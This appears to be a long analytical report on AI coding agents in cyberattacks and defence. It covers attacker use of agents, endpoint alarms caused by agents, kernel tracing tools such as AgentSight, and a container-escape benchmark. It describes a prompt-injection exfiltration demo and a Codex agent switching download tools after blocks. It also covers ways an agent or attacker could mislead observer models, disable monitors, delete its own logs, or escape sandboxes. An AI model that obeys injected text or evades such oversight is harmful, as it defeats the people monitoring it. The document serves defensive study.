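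Beaumont's description of the techniques as ordinary fits Anthropic's findings. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The median account used 16, and several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk used more than 30.

Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because it used an agent to chain the stages of an attack together, which the catalogue has no entry for. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model for lateral movement (moving from one compromised system to others). These findings are reasonable support for the original account, but not independent confirmation, because the same company produced them from its own records.

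### How later cases change the picture

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen attackers in every class it investigated work the way GTG-1002 did. One was a lone French-speaking activist who gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets. Some attackers used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of what the GTG-1002 operators had to build. These frameworks make the part of the operation that Klein considered hardest easier to obtain.

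Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic also found that more autonomous attacks weren't necessarily more harmful, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used agents to evade malware signatures. The agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Clark recommends that defenders look for the attacker's goals, such as reading credentials or copying a database. As with LameHug, defenders can do this without first determining whether a person, a script or a model wrote the commands.

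The 2026 report also addresses some of the earlier criticism. It includes indicators of compromise for several groups and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, snippets of malicious code and prompts.

However, the same report describes a weakness in the evidence held by model providers. For a month, the activist used only stolen API keys and mixed the attack traffic with the legitimate traffic of the keys' owners, so the provider's logs would initially point to a customer who was also a victim. If an attacker uses a different company's model, Anthropic may have no record.

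Records from the attacker's machine can fill some of these gaps. In July 2026, Unit 42 reported on an agent that accidentally exposed its files by starting a file server in its home directory. The session logs and settings showed that the attacker mainly used the DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. Researchers could read the attacker's instructions and see the agent trying various attacks, according to IT Brew. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an attempt to exploit a flaw in Langflow failed.

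VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes a similar find by the research group OpenAnalysis. The group received a compromised computer on which attackers had installed Claude and Codex, and recovered prompts, tool calls and files generated during the attacks. Investigators can use such records to connect an instruction to the command that followed it without the provider's help, but they usually get them only when an attacker makes a mistake. They also need to compare the agent's logs with the victims' records, because an agent that exaggerates its success will also do so in its logs.

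## Sophos's data on coding agents that trigger malware alarms

Clark recommends looking for an attacker's goals, which works best when ordinary programs rarely do what an attacker would do. But coding agents also read stored credentials, download programs and change start-up settings for the developers who use them, and endpoint security software sometimes blocks them as it would an intruder.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, covers seven days of detections on Windows computers in June. The detections came from behavioural rules, which match what a program does rather than its file. Sophos selected those where an agent had started the detected process, directly or through other processes, and sorted them by the attack categories in MITRE ATT&CK. It counted unique machines, so repeated attempts at a blocked command on one machine counted once.

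Some of Sophos's rules block the action, while silent rules only record it. Of the alarms from blocking rules, 56.2% were for credential access and 28.8% were for execution, meaning attempts to run code in ways that attackers favour. Another 4.1% came from a protection mode that stopped agents from running little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious. Some may have been little known because a developer had just compiled them.

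The silent rules produced a different mix, with evasion at 38.5%, command and control (communication with an attacker's server) at 34.0% and execution at 11.1%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting other processes and writing commands that resemble attackers' commands.

### Three alarms, and whether they should still sound

GStack, a popular set of skills for coding agents, includes one that lets the agent operate a web browser. When Claude Code used this skill, it started a chain of processes that ended with PowerShell decrypting data the browser had stored. Windows ties this encryption to the user's account, so a program running under that account can have Windows decrypt the data. Sophos has a rule to detect this because password stealers do it too, and that rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access detections.

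Sophos considers the session almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should still have fired. This is sensible because a malicious skill like those on ClawHub could leave much the same record and could steal logins before an analyst identified it. Blocking a harmless skill only interrupts a browser session.

In the second example, Codex was trying to download Python from its official website and install it. It called a Windows certificate tool that can also download files, and Sophos blocked the call. Codex tried several variations and then switched to a Windows tool for background transfers, which another rule blocked. Attackers use both tools to download malware without bringing their own downloader.

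This alarm is the hardest to justify leaving unchanged. The Hacker News (2026) suggests considering the reputation of the download's source, which would have let this installer through. Such an exception is fairly safe for a site where one publisher releases its own software, but much riskier for a site that hosts anyone's files.

Sophos is more interested in the switch between tools. A change of method after a block used to suggest a live attacker, because a simple script repeats itself or stops, but harmless agents now routinely change methods too. Sophos also writes that Codex chose these tools unprompted. But the timeline Sophos published has a ten-minute gap and includes none of the user's messages, so readers can't rule out that the user told Codex to try something else.

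In the third example, Cursor ran a PowerShell script that tried to place a second script in the Windows startup folder. Files in this folder run each time the user logs in, so malware uses it to survive a restart. Sophos blocked the write but didn't have the second script's contents. The script's name suggested only that it launched an application called EZConvert.

This rule should keep firing. Few coding tasks need such a change, and a developer who wants it can make it by hand. The script would also keep running long after the agent's session ended. As in Pillar's findings, the agent would be writing a file that a trusted program later runs, in this case Windows itself.

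Sophos has already changed one rule because of agents. It wrote the rule more than five years ago to catch PowerShell commands that attackers had lightly disguised by formatting text in a particular way. Agents often format commands similarly without trying to hide anything. As agents spread, rules based on how a command is written will probably lose the most accuracy, because a command's style is a weak sign of harm. Rules that detect actions such as reading saved passwords should be less affected, because those actions are risky whoever performs them.

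### What the percentages leave out

Sophos's percentages are shares of the detections that agents caused, so they don't show what share of all credential alarms came from agents or how often an agent sets off an alarm. Sophos doesn't report how many machines were in the data or how many ran an agent, and it gives no separate rates for Claude Code, Cursor or Codex.

The sample could be small. The three published shares of blocking detections could come from as few as 73 detections (41, 21 and 3), and the four shares within credential access could come from as few as 47 (20, 17, 6 and 4). Much larger totals would also fit.

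The data also comes from one company's customers. Sophos calls it a "first-pass, short signal dump" but still concludes that "the trend line is clear", though the shift is not large. One week of data can't establish a trend, but CrowdStrike, another endpoint security company, somewhat supports the claim by reporting "significant growth" in the leads that agents generate for its threat hunters.

Sophos also had to judge intent from the surrounding activity. In one session, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that accessed the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. Sophos doesn't say whether this was malicious, only that it would be enough to get an analyst on a call. The process tree isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't contain the user's request. Tools such as AgentSight try to link the request to the activity that follows.

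### Why a small rise in false alarms matters

Suppose attackers have broken into 5 of a company's 10,000 machines, and security software raises an alarm on 90% of compromised machines. The example uses none of Sophos's figures. The table shows the effect of an increase in the false alarm rate on clean machines from 0.1% to 1%.

| Clean machines with a false alarm | Real alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are real |
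|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | About 31% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 100 | About 4% |

The software detects intrusions equally well in both rows, but an analyst has to examine about 23 alarms to find a real one, up from about three. At 15 minutes per alarm, the time needed to examine all the alarms grows from under four hours to about 26.

A modest number of coding agents could cause all 90 additional false alarms. This would happen if 1,000 of the machines ran an agent and 9% of those set off an alarm.

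Agents also take so many actions that even an accurate rule can raise many false alarms. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the search and security software company recorded what coding agents did on more than 1,100 of its own machines. The company logged over 13 million events in the two months after a rollout in May 2026. A rule that wrongly flagged one event in 10,000 would have raised about 1,300 false alarms.

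The agents at Elastic read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They constantly read .env files, which hold connection settings and often passwords, so an alarm on every read would be useless. Elastic suggests comparing each machine with its own history. If a machine normally has about four reads of credential files a day, twenty in an hour outside the project folder would deserve attention.

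Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, are more doubtful about such baselines. They argue that the range of legitimate behaviour is very broad because an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt. This is a strong objection to a baseline for everything an agent does, but a weaker one to Elastic's suggestion, which covers one sensitive action on one machine.

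Elastic's data includes the number of machines, which Sophos's data lacks, but it records actions rather than alarms, so combining the two would not give a false alarm rate.

### Alarms that other companies investigated

Elastic separately describes a Mac on which Claude Code set off several alarms on 23 July 2026. Programs that Claude Code had started logged in to a web application through a temporary public address, made a service on the Mac reachable from the internet, and installed start-up entries to keep the connection alive. An attacker might do this to keep access to a computer, or a developer might do it to check a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic leaves both explanations open and recommends treating such activity as severe, because it can expose the machine whatever the motive.

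*Codex Red*, from the security company Huntress, describes a computer on which an agent and real attackers both set off alarms. In March 2026, a developer told Codex that a Linux machine's fans were very loud. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which stopped the noise, but the cause was a hidden program mining cryptocurrency. The developer later installed Huntress's EDR software, which flagged commands from at least two attackers. It also flagged commands from Codex, because the agent's checks of a local web application looked like an intruder's reconnaissance.

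To separate them, Huntress's analysts had to read Codex's session logs and chat history and match the timestamps. This took time while attackers were still active on the machine. The attackers went on to steal login keys and cloud credentials.

Sophos's casework also gives a rough idea of how often analysts encounter harmless agents. The company's *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 AI-tagged cases from the year to June 2026. It classes 34 as genuine attacks and 25 as harmless AI developer tools that had triggered behavioural detections.

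### Exempting known agents

The quickest fix, and a tempting one, is to make the security software ignore everything a known agent starts. A user reports in *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, that SentinelOne's EDR software quarantines Google's Antigravity as ransomware whenever Antigravity runs. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but a developer in that position can't use the agent without an exemption.

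SentinelOne also reports that on 24 March 2026, Claude Code updated LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, to a version that an attacker had infected. SentinelOne's software stopped the infected code because a Python process was decoding and running hidden instructions. If the software had exempted every process running under Claude Code, it would have let the infected code run.

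SentinelOne's headline describes Claude as the attacker, although Claude had only installed a bad update. The account is promotional, but its central point doesn't depend on trusting the vendor. Code that runs during an installation is normally a descendant process of whatever started the installation, so malware in a package will often run under a trusted agent.

The same could have happened in the Huntress case. The attackers probably got in through a known flaw in the software behind one of the developer's AI-built web applications. If Codex had started that application, the attackers' commands would also have run as descendant processes of Codex.

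An exemption can also cover the wrong program. Sophos's casework includes a malware loader distributed as "claude.exe", which an exemption based on the file name would have let through. Checking the vendor's digital signature would prevent this, but it would not help with LiteLLM, where the agent was genuine. An exemption is also unlikely to stay secret, because language models have cut the time needed to study endpoint products from weeks to days, as Elze (2026) reports in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*.

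The share of alarms that are real, the usual measure of alarm quality, could change little even if an exemption made the software miss an intrusion. If an exemption at the hypothetical company brought false alarms back down to 0.1%, but one of the five intrusions ran through an agent, the software would detect 3.6 intrusions on average, down from 4.5. About 26% of alarms would be real, close to the original 31%, and no alarm would point to the missed intrusion.

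### Rules that take the process tree into account

A less drastic remedy is to treat an alarm differently when an agent directly or indirectly started the process. The Hacker News proposes relaxing some execution rules according to the agent's process, its working folder or the source of a download, while keeping the rules on credentials. This matches the risks in Sophos's examples fairly well. However, a hijacked agent has the same process name and working folder as an uncompromised one, so the rules should be relaxed only for actions that would do little harm if an attacker requested them.

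A rule from Elastic (2026) does the opposite, raising an alert to critical if an AI tool appears anywhere in the recorded ancestry of the process involved, because the alert could be a sign of prompt injection or a malicious skill. On a machine that uses GStack's browser skill every day, this approach could put routine activity at the top of the queue. Its mistakes are safer, though, because malware named "claude.exe" would get more attention, whereas an exemption would hide it.

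Both approaches depend on recognising the agent. Hernández and Lo Prete of Sysdig found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex each look different to the operating system. Gemini CLI runs inside Node.js, an interpreter that many unrelated programs use, so its process name doesn't identify it. In one session they recorded, an agent went through five rounds of its loop in ten seconds, and the kernel logged 64 program launches while the developer saw one reply.

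The agent can also be missing from the process tree altogether. If Sophos had not blocked Cursor's startup script, Windows would have run it at the next login with no agent among its ancestors. Similarly, on the Mac that Elastic examined, a program for exposing local services first ran from a shell, and later activity appeared under the system's start-up process.

### Limits on what agents may do

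Blocking an agent's action also prevents the alarm it would cause. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts many open-source cloud projects, describes Prempti, a tool that checks each tool call an agent makes against a set of rules, then denies it, allows it or asks the user. Prempti also has a mode that only records what it would have decided. CNCF recommends using this mode first so that teams can adjust the rules before they block anyone's work.

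This kind of control checks the request but not everything that happens after it is approved. The LiteLLM update would probably have looked like an ordinary package update, and the infected code ran afterwards. EDR software therefore still has to monitor the processes that an approved command starts.

Permission prompts are also a weak safeguard, because people approve most of them and developers can turn them off. Claude Code was running in a mode that bypasses prompts in the SentinelOne case and in the Sophos session that read browser credentials, and Elastic found similar settings in sessions on the Mac. Administrators can block this mode, and Elastic's detection rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* can alert companies when someone uses it.

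Hernández and Lo Prete argue that an agent's built-in limits are in the wrong place, because the agent's own code enforces them and a manipulated agent may disable them. This is a fair criticism of permission prompts and of hooks like the ones Elastic used for its records, which a developer with administrator rights can remove. By default, Cursor also lets an action proceed if the hook program fails. But the criticism is too broad, because the operating system enforces the file restrictions in sandboxes such as Codex's. Even there, the flaws Cato found show that an agent may be able to tamper with the program that applies the restrictions.

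The Codex example suggests that limiting access to a resource works better than banning individual tools. A ban on one download tool led the agent to try another, and a longer list of banned tools might only have prolonged the search. If the sandbox prevents every process from reading the browser's stored logins, the agent can't get them by switching programs.

Such a limit would also make the remaining alarms easier to interpret. At present, an analyst who sees an agent decrypting browser data has to guess whether the user wanted that. If the company forbids it and the sandbox is supposed to prevent it, the alarm means that the sandbox has failed or the agent is running outside it, and either way the analyst has something to fix.

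## AgentSight and tracing an agent from the operating system kernel

An analyst who sees a coding agent decrypting saved browser logins, as in Sophos's data, has to find out whether the user asked for it. The agent's log may contain the request, and the operating system can record the actions, but someone still has to match the two. AgentSight, a research tool that Zheng and colleagues presented in August 2025, collects both from outside the agent and tries to match them automatically.

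### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the distance between an agent's intent and its recorded actions. Analysts can often close a similar gap in ordinary programs by reading the code, but an agent's purpose is in its prompts, which the kernel doesn't interpret.

Most monitoring tools record either what happens in the agent's application or what happens in the operating system, but not both. Langfuse and LangSmith record the prompts, replies and tool calls that an application reports, but usually miss what a script does once a tool call has started it. Falco and Tracee record system calls, but not the request behind them. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is tidying up code when a malicious search result leads it to insert a backdoor. The application's record shows only that a script ran successfully, and the system's record shows only that a shell wrote to a file, so neither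 reveals the attack.

### How AgentSight collects the evidence

Traffic between an agent and its model is encrypted, but the agent's program has the text in readable form before encrypting it and after decrypting it. AgentSight uses eBPF to place probes on the functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that take outgoing text and return incoming text. Whenever the agent calls one of these functions, the probe copies the text. Models often send their replies in small fragments, so AgentSight has to reassemble them.

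AgentSight also uses probes in the kernel to record new processes, opened files and network connections. Every program on the computer produces such events, so AgentSight filters them. It follows the agent's process and all its descendants, and discards events from other processes. The filter runs inside the kernel to avoid copying irrelevant events out. It doesn't depend on program names, so it still works if the agent switches download tools.

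### Matching replies to actions

AgentSight uses three clues to match each action to the model reply that led to it. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the system call.

For example, the model might ask to run a script, and 80 milliseconds later a shell that the agent started opens a file with that script's name. All three clues support linking the file access to the model's request. But if the script then starts a compiler that runs for four minutes, most of the compiler's activity falls outside the time window and involves files not named in the reply. Only the line of descent still connects the compiler to the agent, and that doesn't show which reply led to the activity.

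Matching is also harder when several agents work at once. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, warn that matching by time is then unsafe because it can blame one agent for what another did. They think a false attribution can be worse than admitting that the cause is unknown. Their tool links a command to a process only when exactly one recorded process fits. This rule still failed in some tests because, when the recorder had missed the right process, a wrong one could be the only match. Zheng and colleagues' claim that their clues "definitively establish" cause and effect is therefore too strong.

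AgentSight then turns the matched events into a log and gives it to a second language model instructed to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. The model runs in parallel with the agent, so AgentSight can report an attack but doesn't prevent one.

### The prompt-injection demonstration

To test AgentSight against prompt injection, Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, which were disguised as a necessary part of the build. They told the agent to read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. The agent complied. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from fetching the page to sending the data, and merged them into 37. The second model reported an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions didn't fit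 its stated goal.

Context helps here because many harmless programs read the list of user accounts to look up a name, so an alarm on every read would be useless. The combined record shows that the agent read the list after visiting a web page and then uploaded it, which building a C project doesn't require.

However, this is a single attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often they repeated it or how the second model judged harmless builds. Their other two case studies concern efficiency. In one, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and in the other, six agents working as a team delayed each other by locking files. These case studies can't establish what share of attacks AgentSight would catch or how often it would raise false alarms. Measuring those rates would require many attacks and many harmless sessions, including some that resemble attacks, such as a user asking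 an agent to send a system file to a support team.

The field has little of this evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions to their causes, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain.

The demonstration also depended on a clear conflict between the user's request and the agent's actions. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the legitimate user's prompt contained the instructions to steal credentials. AgentSight could have recorded both the prompt and the theft, but a check for inconsistency might have found nothing wrong because the theft matched the prompt.

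### What tracing costs

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. Bao, Liu and colleagues later timed AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs each, while testing their own tracing system in *AgentLoupe* (2026). The table shows how much longer the tasks took with AgentSight.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
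|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The "less than 3%" overhead claimed for AgentSight is an average, and two of the three original tasks exceeded 3%. Zheng and colleagues call the figure CPU overhead in their current documentation, but the original test measured completion time.

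The matching averages suggest the overall figure is about right, but the results for individual tasks are less reliable. In the original code-writing test, the difference was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 22.5 seconds, which ordinary variation in the model's speed could produce. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

Kernel probes still add little overhead compared with repeatedly checking the system from outside the kernel. Wong and Chen's portable collector, which works that way, made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer, and it could miss anything that happened between checks.

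### Three later systems

AgentSight needs traffic it can read, an unbroken chain of parent and child processes leading back to the agent, a reliable second model and an uncompromised kernel. Three systems from 2026 handle some of these requirements differently.

AgentLoupe also reads the agent's traffic, but it attaches labels to the files and network connections the agent uses. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tracks processes and files without reading any prompts, and describes it as complementary to AgentSight. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that restricts what an agent can do and assumes the agent may be hostile.

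| | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden | ClawLess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption inside the agent's program | Needs probes in the right place | No problem, because it reads no prompts | No problem, because it reads no prompts |
| Delayed work or unrelated processes | Labels on files and connections | Markers on files | Limits on the agent and its scripts, but no tracing |
| A misled observer model | No solution | No model to mislead | No model to mislead |
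| An agent with kernel privileges | Not discussed | Assumes this hasn't happened | Shields the host kernel, but assumes the shield has no flaws |
| Purpose | Observing | Observing | Enforcing |
| Evidence | Two case studies and timings | One scripted scenario and timings | No measurements |

### Encryption inside the agent's program

By default, AgentSight's probes look for the computer's shared encryption library. They capture nothing from Claude Code, which has its own copy of the encryption code inside its program file, or from Gemini CLI and other Node.js programs, which use the copy inside Node.js. According to the documentation from Zheng and colleagues, AgentSight now finds the right file automatically when it starts the agent. If Claude Code is already running, the user has to supply the file's location.

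This approach doesn't work for Cursor. Cursor's encryption code is in a component without the usual function names and in a separate helper process, and the traffic is in a format that AgentSight can't interpret. AgentSight reads Cursor's own session files instead. That loses much of the benefit of observing from outside, because an agent's logs can be incomplete, disabled or altered, as Zheng and colleagues themselves warn. AgentSight also relies on session files on Windows and macOS, where its eBPF probes don't run, so it could not have captured kernel events on the Windows computers in Sophos's data.

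A hijacked agent could also start a separate program with its own encryption code and use it to contact another model. AgentSight's kernel probes would show the new program and its connection, but the trace might not include the program's conversation with the model. A trace with actions but no prompts may therefore mean that the capture failed.

AgentLoupe has the same weakness. It looks for keywords typical of messages in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and it creates a label only when it recognises a prompt. If it misses the prompt, the actions that follow may have no label or an old one. It also captures only about 128 kilobytes of text from each call to the encryption library. It flags longer text as incomplete, but the missing part could contain a malicious instruction.

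Agent-Warden avoids the problem by starting from a process that its operator has designated as the agent. It can therefore show that a file came from the agent, but not which request led to it.

### Delayed work and unrelated processes

A filter that follows only the agent's descendant processes would miss many of the attacks in earlier sections. In Cursor's Python flaw and the Docker finding, a program that the agent hadn't started carried out the attack, as would have happened with the startup script that Sophos blocked.

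AgentLoupe gives each new independent prompt its own label. A new process inherits the label of the process that started it. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Labels also pass through network connections. AgentLoupe therefore doesn't rely on a time window to link a prompt to its effects.

Bao and colleagues tested this with two attacks. In one, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler ran the script, which opened a connection that gave an attacker control of a shell. The scheduler received the label when it opened the agent's files, even though it wasn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentLoupe could trace the connection back to the conversation in which the agent wrote the script.

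In the other test, an agent added a malicious instruction to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. A later session read the file and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both connections. They are probably right, because neither process ancestry nor a half-second window can link the events. But they don't report running AgentSight on either attack, and they list that comparison as future work.

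Agent-Warden uses a simpler marker, which shows only whether something is connected to the agent. If *m* is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one, then each time something passes from *x* to *y*, the new value is

*m*(*y*) = *m*(*y*) OR *m*(*x*).

The rule applies when a process starts another process or reads or writes a file. It also applies when a process ends, passing its marker up to the process that started it. Cui and colleagues added this last case so that short-lived helper processes would not break the chain.

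The Agent-Warden evaluation used one scripted scenario, in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two versions on each of two computers. The tool therefore works consistently in that scenario, but the test doesn't show how often it would lose track of an agent doing varied work. Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic workload by 0.2% to 3.5% on average. On the faster computer, the slowdown was smaller than the variation between runs.

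This approach also has a weakness, because the formula never returns a marker to 0 while the process or file exists. If a backup program reads one marked file, Agent-Warden marks the program and then everything else it writes. Much of the computer could soon appear connected to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Users can also make labels expire, but an attack delayed past the expiry would escape tracking. Neither group has measured how often its tool makes false connections or misses real ones on realistic work.

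Markers can also disappear when the computer restarts. Agent-Warden keeps its markers in memory, so it loses them on a restart and can lose them when memory runs short. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel memory, and Bao and colleagues describe no way of restoring them after a restart. A malicious start-up entry that runs after the restart might therefore no longer be linked to the agent.

Agent-Warden also can't follow data that passes through shared memory, or through files that a program accesses without the usual read and write calls. Some ordinary programs work this way, so it can lose track of data even when nobody is trying to evade it.

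### When the observing model is misled

AgentSight's second model is as open to prompt injection as the agent it monitors, because the record it reads can include the attacker's own text. In the demonstration, the hidden instructions were addressed to the coding agent, but an attacker who knew about AgentSight could add a passage addressed to the second model, for example claiming that the upload was an approved test. Zheng and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

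AgentLoupe sends its traces to a language model as well. In the scheduled-script attack, the model gave the highest threat level in the test, 5, with a confidence of 0.95. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured its accuracy. AgentLoupe lists the events behind each finding, so an analyst can check them. Even if the model is misled, the trace remains, and fixed rules can still flag an obvious danger in it, such as a login key leaving the computer.

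A model can be a poor judge even when nobody attacks it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making coding agents follow project rules, such as running tests before saving a change to the project's history. One of them, a language model that approved or blocked each tool call, led to the right outcome in only 44 of 114 sessions that broke a rule, and it wrongly interfered in 28 of 76 that complied. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentSight, whose observer also has information about what happens after a tool call starts, but it shows why a high confidence score in one case study is weak evidence.

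### Observing an action and stopping it

AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden only observe agents, so a company that wants to stop an agent from deleting a file needs another mechanism that can block the system call before it takes effect.

Whether an eBPF program can block an operation depends on where it attaches to the kernel. Galletta (2026) explains in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* that programs attached to Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run where the kernel decides whether to allow an operation, and can deny it. Programs attached to tracepoints or kprobes, the kinds of probe AgentSight uses, can't deny operations.

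ClawLess is meant to enforce a written policy on what an agent does. Lu and colleagues assume that agents can mount sophisticated attacks and will eventually be "lured to become malicious". ClawLess runs the agent on a user-space kernel such as gVisor and checks the agent's system calls against the policy. Scripts that the agent downloads or writes run in a stricter sandbox inside that environment.

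The policy's rules can depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a rule can forbid an agent from sending anything over an outside connection once it has read a sensitive file. Another permission lets an agent refer to a password without reading it. Before the agent starts, an automated solver checks whether the settings contradict the policy's general principles, such as the rule that a downloaded script must never have more access than the agent.

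Lu and colleagues call these policies "formally verified", but the solver verifies only the settings, not the software that enforces them. Their example code attaches its check to a tracepoint, which can't refuse a system call, and doesn't show what happens when the check fails. The user-space kernel could refuse the call, since it handles the agent's requests, but Lu and colleagues don't explain how the kernel and the check would work together. The paper has no evaluation, so ClawLess is best treated as a design.

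The rule about sensitive files is also hard to apply in practice, because an agent that uses a remote model needs an outside connection to query the model. A strict version of the rule would disable the agent as soon as it read a sensitive file. An exception for the model provider would keep the agent working, but the agent could then send the file's contents to the provider in its next prompt.

ActPlane, which shares three authors with AgentSight, has been tested more. It uses LSM hooks to block an action before it happens and tracepoints to kill a process afterwards. In the test of project rules, it detected 77% of violations, including many inside scripts, where the tools that checked only tool calls found almost nothing. It also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 compliant sessions (24%), although the researchers had deliberately made those sessions resemble violations.

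ActPlane also sends the agent an explanation when it intervenes. Agents complied after 98% of detections when they received an explanation, compared with 31% when they received only a generic refusal. Explanations may help in cases like the one in Sophos's data, where a Codex agent tried another tool after its download was blocked. But a hijacked agent might not comply, so the explanation can't replace the block.

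On 361 workplace tasks that invited unsafe behaviour, ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. It lengthened recorded agent work by 1.9% and a large compilation by up to 8.4%.

Agent-Warden's developers have also moved on to enforcement with *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026). For each listed file, a person decides whether a task may use it freely, may use it but then loses network access, or may not use it. The kernel enforces these decisions, and the loss of network access spreads through files and local connections much as Agent-Warden's markers do. ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. Its overhead was 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical computer, but the test programs did little except open and read files. An agent that spends most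 of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down much less.

When a marked process ends, Agent-Warden also marks the process that started it. ContractWarden deliberately doesn't pass its restriction on to the starting process. An unnecessary restriction can cut off a working program, which is more harmful than the extra event an analyst has to check after an unnecessary marker.

ContractWarden can't protect a file that nobody listed, and it depends on people choosing carefully. They may not, since users tend to approve most permission prompts, although one decision before a task may get more attention than a long series of prompts.

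Kernel enforcement is most reliable for actions that are always forbidden. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, recommends kernel enforcement as a backstop, because system calls alone don't show whether an action suits the user's request. For example, the kernel is a good place to block all agents from reading saved browser passwords, but a rule that an agent may send only the emails its user wants has to be applied elsewhere.

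### The trusted kernel

All these systems depend on an intact kernel, because an attacker who controls the kernel can remove the probes, change the labels or supply false events. Cui and colleagues state this assumption for both of their systems, as do Galletta and the ActPlane paper for theirs. Zheng and colleagues call AgentSight's observation points "tamper-proof", which is true only while the agent lacks the privileges to tamper with them.

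An agent may be able to get those privileges without a kernel flaw. AgentSight's probes need administrator rights, while the agent it starts runs as an ordinary user. But some developers let their accounts use administrator rights without a password, and on those machines AgentSight's live view turns on its kernel probes automatically. An agent running under the same account could use those rights to switch the monitor off.

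The stored evidence may be even easier to attack. By default, AgentSight saves each recorded session in the folder where the user started it, which may be the agent's project folder. On Linux, a user who can write to a folder can normally delete any file in it, even one that belongs to the administrator, so an agent with ordinary permissions might be able to delete the record of its own actions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no established guarantee that tampering would be detectable in any of the systems it reviewed.

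Sending the records to another computer as they are made would reduce this risk. An agent that later took over the kernel could falsify new records but not erase the ones already sent. The sent records also need protection, because they can contain prompts, replies and other private data.

ClawLess reduces the danger to the host kernel by putting a user-space kernel between it and the agent. Lu and colleagues count one published vulnerability in that type of sandbox over ten years, compared with 37 in Docker, though these counts also reflect how widely people use and examine each product. They assume that their own trusted components have no flaws, while conceding that flawless software doesn't exist. That assumption is uncomfortable because ClawLess is designed to contain an agent that can attack any security mechanism.

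A microVM isolates an agent more strongly than a container does, but it makes the agent harder to monitor. A monitor inside the microVM runs on the same kernel as the agent, so an agent that takes over that kernel can disable the monitor. A monitor on the host is better protected but can't observe individual processes inside the virtual machine, as is the case with Claude Cowork. With a container, the host's kernel can record the agent's activity directly, but the same kernel must also keep the agent contained.

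## SandboxEscapeBench and whether a container holds an agent

A container holds an agent only if the shared kernel has no flaw the agent can use and nobody has given the container too much access. SandboxEscapeBench measures how often agents escape when one of these conditions fails. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues built it at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and describe it in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026).

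### How the benchmark works

Marchand and colleagues created 18 tasks and added a known weakness to each, so an agent can succeed without discovering a new one. Four tasks involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the runtime, which creates each container and sets its privileges, and six involve the kernel. Eight of the 18 weaknesses are bad settings, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. The other ten are software flaws published between 2016 and 2024.

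A security expert rated each task by how long a professional would need, from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours). Two other experts rated them independently, and no two ratings of a task differed by more than two points.

For safety, each container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined to that machine, away from the researchers' own computers. The agent proves that it has escaped by submitting a secret string from a file in the virtual machine but outside the container.

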